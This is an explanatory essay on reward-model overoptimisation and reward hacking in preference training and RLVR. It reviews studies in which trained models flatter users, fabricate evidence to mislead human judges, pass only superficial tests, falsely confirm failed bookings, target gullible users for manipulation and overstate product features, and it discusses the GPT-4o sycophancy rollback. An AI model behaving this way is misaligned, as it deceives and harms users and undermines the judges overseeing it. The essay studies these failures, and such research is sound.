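If errors instead follow a normal distribution, an error of one million would have a probability of about $e^{-5 \times 10^{11}}$, and producing it once in 10,000 responses would incur a penalty of about 5 million points. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit.

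To find out which case applies, the team examined two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored random strings of tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. The team also searched for token sequences that Starling overrates. The best one scored about 1.9 points above Llama's average, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 to the divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02 points.

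These results suggest that catastrophic failure is unlikely for the models tested. But the independence assumption probably fails in practice, as the team says, because the responses a reward model overrates are likely to differ in quality from the rest. Future reward models could also have heavier tails. Capping the reward prevents heavy tails because it bounds the score, but a capped score can still be wrong.

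### When to stop, and when to ask again

More comparisons allow a policy to move further before its true score falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how much further. In their theory, the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ responses. A judge's choices say nothing about responses outside the comparisons, so training can do no better than find the best of those $2M$. The gain is therefore at most about

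$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(2M)\}}$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. With 1,000 comparisons, the data limit the gain to 3.9 standard deviations. With a million, the limit is 5.4. The formula also suggests where to stop. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(2M)$, which is 7.6 for 1,000 comparisons and 14.5 for a million, moving further cannot raise the limit and gives the policy more room to exploit errors.

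The team tested the dependence on data by using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used them to select among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The highest true score that each reward model achieved rose almost linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, and a linear fit explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The fit still explained about 95% when the team added enough noise to flip 33.6% of the labels, which supports the view that noise is the least harmful of the three errors.

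For the smallest reward model, a curve based on $\log M$ fitted about as well, so the square-root form is less certain than the slow growth. The fit also supports the theory only indirectly. The theory allows for little generalisation by the reward model, but the experiment tested every reward model on prompts that were not in its training data. The experiment also did not train a policy, and a set of 8,192 samples would almost never include a one-in-a-million response like the advice about pliers.

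Knowing when to stop training is harder in practice than in these simulations. Aouad and colleagues could find the peak because they had the true score. A developer sees only the reward model's score, which keeps rising even as quality begins to fall, and needs new human judgments to notice the decline.

Those judgments can do more than say when to stop. If developers retrain the reward model on them and continue, Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve predicts that dividing a distance $d$ into $k$ rounds raises the final true score by

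$$b_2\, d \log k$$

Compared with one round, two rounds gain $0.69\,b_2 d$ and four rounds gain twice that, so each extra round adds less than the one before. The prediction assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that distances add up.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports a simulation of repeated relabelling, again with a reward model as the judge. Overoptimisation decreased over successive rounds as the reward models came closer to the true score, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice, though it left the policy less room to improve. A restart also discards any unusual responses the policy had learned to give. The new reward model may score those responses accurately, but the policy has to find them again.

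New comparisons help more than reusing old ones. Gao and colleagues trained some reward models on 2,000 comparisons, barely enough to beat chance. Training on the same 2,000 four times did not improve the true score, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

### Several reward models at once

Developers who can't keep collecting judgments may train several reward models and combine their scores. Models trained on the same comparisons should score familiar responses similarly but may differ on unfamiliar ones, so a wide spread of scores is a warning sign of extrapolation error. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) introduced cautious ways to combine the scores. One uses the lowest score from any model, and another reduces the average score when the scores vary.

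An ensemble of reward models helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Suppose five reward models have errors of the same size and the correlation between any two is 0.5. Averaging their scores reduces the typical error by 23%, and averaging infinitely many would reduce it by only 29%. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), earlier experiments found that ensembles hold up better when their members are pretrained separately than when they differ only in fine-tuning. Even the separately pretrained members shared some failures, which policies could exploit. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) likewise concludes that ensembles reduce this exploitation but do not end it unless they gain information about unfamiliar responses.

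This kind of caution works against exploration. An ensemble that lowers the score of every response its members disagree about will discourage brilliant answers as well as bad ones. An exploration bonus does the opposite, raising the scores of responses the members disagree about. Developers can combine the two approaches by collecting data optimistically and training the released model cautiously, as Jia's method does. Disagreement may not be a good guide to which responses need labels, though. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* reports that in 2022 Gleave and Irving used it to choose new comparisons for language reward models and did no better than by choosing at random.

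### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A reward model can also be accurate but still unhelpful. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the better response higher. This doesn't measure how far apart the two scores are, and reinforcement learning depends on that gap.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures the gaps between scores by *reward variance*, the variance of the scores across the policy's own responses to a prompt. If a policy recommends soap half the time and thread half the time, and thread scores 1 point higher, the variance is 0.25. If thread scores only 0.01 points higher, the variance is 0.000025, even though the reward model still ranks the two responses perfectly.

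The team proves that when variance is low, the objective is almost flat, so training progresses slowly. The minimum time needed for a given improvement scales as the variance to the power of −1/3, so it is ten times as long for a reward model with a thousandth of the variance.

Reward variance is also low when the policy almost never gives the better answer, which is why training starts slowly on rare responses. One policy can therefore learn quickly from a reward model that barely changes another.

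To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, to stand in for human preferences. They trained their own reward models on comparisons between the policy's responses and comparisons between responses in the UltraFeedback dataset, mixed in different proportions. They also made an artificial reward that ranked every response exactly as ArmoRM did but with smaller gaps between scores. All the scores were on a common scale.

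| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's responses only | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Learned from an equal mixture | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Learned from UltraFeedback only | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM's ranking with smaller gaps | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained Pythia-2.8B with each reward and measured the improvement with ArmoRM, which served as the true reward. The reward that ranked responses perfectly but with small gaps between their scores led to much slower progress than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward model raised the ArmoRM score faster than training on ArmoRM directly. With longer training, the ArmoRM score levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and sometimes fell.

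After one pass, variance correlated with the improvement in the true score at 0.83, and the average of variance and accuracy correlated with it at 0.94. The exact size of these figures means little because they come from a handful of rewards, one of which the team built to have low variance. High variance alone also doesn't ensure a large improvement in the true score. In a second experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and policies trained on it gained the most reward, but it was inaccurate and the true score did not rise correspondingly.

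The table also shows extrapolation error in an ordinary training set-up. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback ranked 76% of the dataset's pairs correctly but only 59% of the pairs the policy produced. A developer who checked it on a standard benchmark would have overestimated how well it could guide that policy.

### When judges prefer agreement

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user's beliefs even when those beliefs are false. It is a good example of bias because no amount of data will remove it if the judges prefer agreement. Shapira and colleagues work out when training makes sycophancy worse.

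Let $A$ be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}/Z$, and this multiplier averages 1 under the reference model. The change in the probability of agreement is therefore a covariance:

$$P_{\pi^*}(A=1) - P_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(A=1) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(A,\ e^{r/\beta}\right)$$

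Agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher among the reference model's agreeing responses than among its correcting ones.

Suppose a user asks how to remove a stuck ring and adds that hot water must work best because heat makes metal expand. But the heat may make the finger swell. The reference model agrees with the user 20% of the time. Judges prefer agreement by 55% to 45%, a difference that a small survey might miss. This preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2 points. At β = 0.1, agreeing responses get a weight of $e^2$, or 7.39, and correcting ones a weight of 1. Dividing the covariance, $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 6.39 = 1.02$, by $Z = 2.28$ gives an increase of 45 percentage points, so the rate of bad advice more than triples, to 65%.

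Because the theorem uses the exponentiated reward and not the reward itself, training can make agreement more common even when its average reward is lower. Suppose instead that correcting responses all score 0, while 90% of agreeing responses score −0.1 and the remaining 10% are so warm and charming that they score 0.5. Agreement now has the lower average reward, −0.04. At β = 1, training reduces agreement from 20% to 19.7%. At β = 0.1, the charming responses raise agreement to 79%. A developer who tested only gentle training, such as β = 1, or compared only average rewards would expect agreement to fall at β = 0.1.

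Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to the judges. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the judges correctly, agreement gets a higher average reward exactly when the judges' log-odds of preferring it, averaged over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response, are positive. Agreement can therefore win most comparisons and still get a lower average reward. If judges choose it 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, it wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the strong preference for correction in the tenth pair makes the average log-odds slightly negative.

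To see how common such gaps are, the team took questions with known answers and added a user's mistaken belief, for example by suggesting a wrong answer or by challenging a right one with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Correction scored at least as well on the rest, so these reward models do not favour agreement in general, but an average over all prompts would hide the many prompts where they do.

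The gap also predicted the effect of best-of-n selection. Larger values of n made the selected responses more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on prompts where correction had scored higher. The PPO-trained version of the model was more sycophantic than the SFT version across all prompts. The selection result is better evidence because it isolates the effect of the reward on prompts sorted in advance.

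Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is

$$\lambda = \beta \log \frac{\text{average of } e^{r/\beta} \text{ among agreeing responses}}{\text{average of } e^{r/\beta} \text{ among correcting responses}}$$

or zero if this is negative. In the first example it is 0.2 points, which cancels the judges' preference, and in the second it is 0.27. Shapira and colleagues prove that among policies no more sycophantic than the reference model, the resulting policy is the closest to the one that ordinary training aims for. It would still recommend hot water 20% of the time, because the correction prevents an increase and does not remove what was already there.

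They have not tested the correction in training. Using it requires a program that detects agreement with false beliefs, and therefore some way of knowing which beliefs are false. The detector would also become part of the reward, so the policy could learn to agree in ways the detector misses, such as presenting only the facts that support the user's belief.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company released the update on 25 April and began to reverse it on 28 April. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns, including for users' mental health.

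According to OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI said the signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

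Changing the balance between two reward signals can reverse a model's behaviour. Suppose the main signal scores agreeing with a false belief 0.3 points lower than correcting it, while users' ratings score agreeing 0.5 points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, agreeing scores 0.14 points lower overall. If the weights are equal, it scores 0.1 points higher. For a reference model that agrees 20% of the time, at β = 0.1, the 80% weighting reduces agreement to 6% and the equal weighting raises it to 40%. These numbers are only illustrative, because OpenAI has not published such weights.

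Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer a response that shares it. ChatGPT's rating buttons collect this kind of judgment. The ratings come from many people, which reduces noise, and they concern responses the deployed model has just given, which reduces extrapolation error, but neither advantage corrects a bias that users share.

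OpenAI's checks before release had some of the same weakness. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company's offline evaluations missed the problem, and OpenAI had told testers to look at tone and style but did not mention sycophancy. Some testers said the model seemed slightly "off". OpenAI released it anyway, partly because users had responded well in A/B tests, which give different versions of a model to different groups. Those tests measured users' approval, so they could not show that the model had become too good at winning approval.

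## Has preference training taught models strategies that nobody asked for?

Training for approval taught GPT-4o to flatter people and, in 2017 experiments, taught a robot gripper to only look as if it held something. The developers had not asked for either behaviour. Since 2024, several teams have measured how readily language models learn such behaviour.

A behaviour that becomes common after training isn't necessarily new. The starting model may already have shown it occasionally, or the experimenters may have left no honest way to earn the reward. It also matters who approved the behaviour, because a trick that works on a simulated user may not work on a person.

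### Wrong answers that people accept

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested their models on real people. Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, while Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote Python solutions to coding challenges. Both models went through SFT on example solutions and then PPO.

People did not judge the model's outputs during PPO. For the reading task, the team tried two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments and the other on votes from Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This was meant to imitate the people in a pilot study, who had checked each program with about 2.4 simple tests of their own.

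Thirty-five freelancers judged the finished models' answers, with the passage in front of them and three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each one and the option to run it. Both groups earned more money for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after PPO | Wrong responses accepted, before and after PPO |
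|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, evaluations of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

True accuracy hardly changed. In the first row, the judges did worse than chance after PPO. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of judges, depending on the set-up, so a few gullible judges don't explain the results. When the team used true correctness as the reward instead, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often.

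The SFT version of the reading model already invented evidence, but the evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. Some of the model's arguments also switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After PPO, the invented quotations and statistics supported the chosen answer, each argument defended a single answer throughout, and the fallacies were harder to spot.

The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so the judges relied more on running tests. Its wrong programs could pass every test a judge wrote, although training had never used those tests. In one example, its program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the SFT model's program passed 58.3%, yet only the SFT model's program failed the judge's tests. Passing simple tests while failing hard ones is almost exactly what the model was rewarded for. The tangled code is more surprising,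 because readability was not part of the reward.

### Questions without their passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll meant to build on this work, but when they ran the code they found serious problems, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them to fewer than 500. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. A model that answered every answerable question correctly and guessed on the others would be right only about 57% of the time.

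The reward model wasn't given the passage, so its scores couldn't separate real quotations from invented ones. The policy could therefore gain much more reward by sounding convincing than by reading carefully. The SFT version answered "B" 88.5% of the time whatever the question, and when Chandna and colleagues repeated the PPO training, their models gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then reran the Arena version, giving both the policy and the reward model the full passages. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had it reason in writing before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during PPO, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to about 50%.

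In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model but shortened the policy's passages again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full passages seem to account for most of the gain. But accuracy did not fall, and the paper defines reward hacking as rising reward with falling accuracy, so this run showed no reward hacking either. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for reward hacking. They also did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the corrected model's remaining mistakes would have fooled more people.

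In the forum version of the critique, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, Wen's team replied that cutting long inputs is common outside the richest laboratories, and that hiding the passage imitates judges who have no time to check a long document. The second argument is reasonable up to a point, but the judges in the study had three minutes with the passage, while the reward model received none of it.

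The human results still show that people accepted more wrong answers from these trained models, but training might have gone differently if correct answers had been a workable way to earn reward.

The programming result is harder to dismiss. The study's code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the model to write densely, but the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. However, the reward in that task came from two unit tests, not from a model of anyone's preferences. The better-supported half of the study is therefore about an automatic check, though one as superficial as a hurried person's evaluation.

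### Telling users apart

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied training on ratings from users instead of paid annotators. Carroll and the other critics of Wen's study accept in their critique that training on user feedback can reward manipulation.

Language models played the users. In most settings, the user was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which rated each response from 1 to 10. The highest-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The team trained another copy of the same model on these labels with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs, then repeated the process with new conversations.

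They chose four kinds of conversation in which they expected trouble:

- When users described a personal problem such as gambling, the trained model encouraged the habit.
- When users asked for a booking and the booking tool failed, the model falsely confirmed the booking, tried to talk the user out of it, or carried on as if nothing had happened. Users could not see the error and tended to give low ratings if they heard about it.
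- When users were unsure about trying something risky, the model left out the drawbacks.
- When users gave political opinions, the model agreed, however extreme the opinion.

In the conversations about personal problems, the team made only some users open to influence, meaning that they rewarded encouragement, while the others rewarded honest advice. Even when just 2% were open to influence, the model learned to encourage them and give everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the trained model and the starting model.

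Williams and colleagues first used user profiles that hinted at who was gullible. In a follow-up, half the users rewarded encouragement, and the only clue to who they were was favourite colour. They liked red, and the other users liked blue. The model learned to treat the two groups differently, and it learned faster than when the profiles mentioned gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that a word like "gullible" had made the starting model more careful.

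Such targeting doesn't require a plan. The formula for the best policy applies to each prompt separately. KTO's loss differs, but it also rewards whatever scores well on each prompt. Suppose the starting model encourages 1% of gamblers, whatever their favourite colour. Encouragement scores 1 point more than honest advice with users whose favourite colour is red, and 1 point less with those who prefer blue. At β = 0.1, the best policy encourages 99.6% of the red group and about one in 2 million of the blue group.

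Most of the harmful behaviour was almost absent from the starting model, which had already had safety training. The exceptions were political agreement, which was common from the start, and some of the advice about risky choices. KTO has no exploration bonus, so the rest must have first appeared through ordinary sampling. Williams and colleagues sampled 160 conversations per environment in each round. A behaviour with a 1% chance of appearing in each conversation had an 80% chance of appearing at least once in a round, and one with a 0.1% chance had a 15% chance. Training may not have needed a complete example, either. The researchers think that KTO picks up slight differences between acceptable responses, and the behaviour grew more extreme from round to round.

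The set-up made these results likely. The booking tool always failed, and risky choices always turned out well for the simulated user, which the team admits is unrealistic. They wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not to measure how often it would.

In one attempt to prevent this, the researchers had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false confirmations in the booking task, but made the trained model more likely to steer users away from booking. The filter often missed this subtler way of avoiding a bad rating.

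### An assistant that nearly always says yes

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how preference training affects a shopping assistant's honesty. They take the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without regard for its truth.

In each test, a simulated customer wants a feature, such as an 8K screen, and can see only the prices of three products. The assistant is told that the cheapest product has the feature, told that it lacks the feature, or not told either way. A language model then classifies what the assistant claimed. The figures are for Llama-3-8B.

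| Assistant's information | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

False claims were therefore already common before RLHF, at a rate of between one in eight and one in five, so training did not have to discover them. For unstated features, RLHF multiplied the odds of a false claim by about 21. At β = 0.1, the best policy would show the same increase in odds if judges preferred the false claim only 57.5% of the time.

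Liang and colleagues also asked the model multiple-choice questions to estimate its belief $p$ that a statement was true, and recorded $y = 1$ if it told the customer so and 0 if it said the opposite. Their Bullshit Index is

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two. The index is 0 if claims follow beliefs perfectly, or perfectly contradict them as a consistent liar's would, and 1 if the two are unrelated. RLHF raised it by 0.285. The model's answers to the multiple-choice questions suggested that it could still tell which features a product had, so training had mostly changed what it told customers.

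A model that answers yes almost every time will score close to 1 whatever it believes, so a high index may reflect overselling as much as indifference. The trained assistant wasn't completely indifferent, because it was still 30 points less likely to claim a feature when its information ruled the feature out.

In addition to the change in outright false claims, the shopping task showed a 57.8% rise in *paltering*, which means misleading people with true statements. For example, an assistant palters if it praises a fund's past returns and leaves out the risks. The estimated harm from paltering nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 points, on a scale where the best purchase is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, each kind of misleading language also rose, but only by about 8% to 10%.

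The training used no human feedback, although Liang and colleagues call it RLHF. The models came from an earlier project, described in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and also judged the assistant, normally before learning whether the product had the feature. This setup would reward an assistant for falsely saying yes and often penalize it for being honest.

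*RLHS* also tested a remedy in which the judge saw the simulated outcome of the purchase before giving a verdict. Models trained this way told customers when no product had the feature, and customers made better purchases. Judging before the outcome was known was therefore a main cause of the false claims, as one would expect from Silver and Sutton's objection to "prejudgement".

### Audiences, reactions and goblins

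Later studies have found similar effects with other rewards. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social-media users, and told the models to stay truthful. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation.

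*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that training models only to change people's beliefs substantially increases misaligned behaviour. It traces fabricated claims to both deception and hallucination. A made-up statistic may therefore have started as a hallucination rather than a tactic, and training may have made such claims more common because they persuaded people.

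*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a production test in which developers rewarded a chat model for responses likely to receive a "Love" reaction from real users. Each version of the model answered at least a million prompts. Versions trained with more weight on this reward received more Love reactions, but the one with the most weight also began to end conversations unnecessarily. Nobody asked for this behavior, though any chat model can say goodbye. Perhaps users often react warmly to a friendly farewell, and training taught the model to say it too soon.

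Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company had unknowingly given high rewards to such metaphors while training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, which makes goblins about 78 times as frequent there as in other responses. The habit spread to other modes during training. This shows that an accidental reward can change a model's behavior outside the setting where it was given, though the habit is a quirk of style and hardly a strategy.

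### Familiar tactics or a learned strategy?

One skeptical reading is that training only made familiar human tactics more common. People have always invented evidence, oversold products and told others what they wanted to hear, and the text models train on is full of examples. The SFT model in Wen's reading task already fabricated quotations, and Llama-3-8B already made false claims about products.

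*The Policy Cliff* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the result in Wen's reading task was a leap to a different way of behaving, a "Persuasive Sophistry Style". Its evidence is that approval rose by 9.4 points while correctness fell by 1.8. But scores from before and after training can't show whether the change was sudden, and the change in Williams and colleagues' experiments was gradual.

The colour experiment gives better reasons to speak of a learned strategy. There was no reason to expect the starting model to treat people with red armbands differently from people with blue ones. Encouraging a gambler is a familiar tactic, but the rule about whom to encourage came from training. The rule is very simple, and the experimenters planted the pattern it exploits, but making the model's general tendencies stronger or weaker for everyone alike would not have produced it.

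Combinations are harder to classify. Suppose a wrong argument convinces readers only if it cites relevant evidence, keeps to one answer and avoids obvious fallacies, and the starting model does each of these in 20% of attempts. If the three are independent, it does all of them in 0.8% of attempts. A user would rarely see such an argument, but 160 samples would have a 72% chance of including at least one. Training could then make it the usual response. As with the 20-step problem, the model would be combining things it could already do in a new way.

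A direct test would draw thousands of responses from the starting model and show judges the most persuasive wrong ones. If these fooled them as often as the trained model's typical answers did, training would have made an existing ability reliable. The main studies compare ordinary responses before and after training, so they can't show whether the ability was new.

Wen and colleagues also tested their trained programming model with a detector that uses a network's internal activity to identify flawed code. The detector had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to sabotage programs, but on their own model it did little better than guessing. The model may have had no internal sign that it was misleading anyone, or the detector may have been measuring the wrong sign.

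### Useful surprises

Preference training might also produce useful strategies that nobody requested, but none of these experiments looked for one. The closest evidence is the rise from 49% to 72% in the corrected reading task. The experimenters wanted correct answers, though, and a higher score doesn't show that the model found an unexpected way of reading. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* reports models that became more persuasive and better behaved, but the researchers had given them explicit guidance about strategy.

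In Wen's programming task, the trained model made fewer of the obvious errors that judges look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Avoiding those errors is good practice, and training didn't directly reward it. But when a program was still wrong, judges no longer had those errors as a warning sign.

Harmful surprises are also easier to notice, because approval diverges from some independent measure, such as a full set of tests or what the customer bought. A helpful surprise improves both, so it looks like ordinary improvement, and researchers have less reason to ask how the model did it. To find a helpful surprise, they would have to search the trained model's successes for methods that are very rare in samples from the SFT model and absent from the judges' instructions.

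## Do rewards that can be checked take models further than human preferences?

Preference training can miss a good strategy because the model never tries it or because the judge doesn't recognise it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) removes most of the second problem, since length, flattery and familiarity don't affect a unit test or a comparison with a known answer. If RLVR also fails to produce new strategies, poor judgment can't be the only obstacle.

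### What changes when a program does the checking

In practice, checkable rewards mainly let developers train for longer before the policy exploits the reward, because a correct answer stays correct however often the policy gives it. Some developers therefore also drop the KL penalty. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) sets it to zero, citing earlier work in which the penalty did harm when the reward was exact.

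Automatic checks can still miss errors. A program can pass two simple tests and fail harder ones, as in Wen and colleagues' coding experiment. A check on a mathematics problem usually looks only at the final answer, so bad reasoning that ends in the right number earns the full reward.

The policy also still learns from its own samples. GRPO, the algorithm in most of the experiments below, draws a group of responses to each problem and gives response $i$ an *advantage* based on its reward $r_i$:

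$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of eight responses is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong response gets −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem. For a problem the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, all eight responses are wrong 99.2% of the time.

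### The base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. For mathematics, they used Llama 3.1 8B and versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all of which had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. They also tested programming and mathematics with images, using starting models that had already been instruction-tuned.

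The RLVR-trained models did better with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

For example, suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems in 5% of attempts. After training, it solves 60 of them in 90% of attempts and never solves the other 40.

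| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 4 | 19% | 60% |
| 16 | 56% | 60% |
| 64 | 96% | 60% |

The base model overtakes the trained model at 18 attempts. The trained model is clearly the better choice for someone who wants a single answer, although it can no longer solve 40 of the problems.

The loss was much smaller in one of Yue and colleagues' own training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others.

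| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 training steps more than doubled accuracy on the test problems while barely reducing coverage. The next 300 steps raised accuracy with one attempt by 3.2 points but lowered coverage with 256 attempts by 4.4 points.

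Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what an RLVR-trained model can do. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which were among the 23.

### How much the crossover proves

Lucky guesses could explain some of the correct answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems. Of the 6 problems they could assess, the base model had at least one sound solution to 5 and the trained model to 4. The sample is tiny, but the programming tests showed the same crossover, and a guess will hardly ever pass a full set of unit tests.

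The claim that RLVR narrows what a model can solve is less certain. The team compared six reinforcement learning algorithms at k = 256, and three of them matched or slightly beat the base model on the Omni-MATH test problems. All six did so on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. These differences are too small to show new abilities, but they don't show a loss either.

Yue and colleagues also argue that the trained model's solutions are already among the base model's likely outputs. They used the base model to calculate the probabilities of solutions from both models, and the trained model's solutions were at least as predictable as the base model's own. This test covered only two problems. It also averages how predictable each token is given the ones before it, and that average can be high even if the solution depends on one early choice that the base model would almost never make.

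Finally, the training runs were fairly short. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more RLVR could overtake the base model.

### Longer training on unfamiliar puzzles

In 2025, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained ProRL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Wu and colleagues later tested. Training ran for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. They kept a KL penalty but periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy, so that the penalty didn't hold the policy near its starting point. They report that the trained model solved some tasks that the starting model failed on every attempt, and conclude that a model can discover entirely new solution paths through long training.

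The published curves stop at 256, so "every attempt" meant at most 256 attempts. If a model fails 256 times in a row, we can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 1.2%. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the starting model caught up on some puzzles when it had more attempts, and it alone solved more questions than the ProRL model alone did. The starting model had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so the experiment can't show how far RLVR would take a model with only pretraining.

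Steven Byrnes doubts Liu and colleagues' interpretation for a different reason. Their most impressive tasks seem to need long answers with many steps. A model that becomes more reliable at each familiar step can go from never finishing such tasks to usually finishing them, as in his 20-step example.

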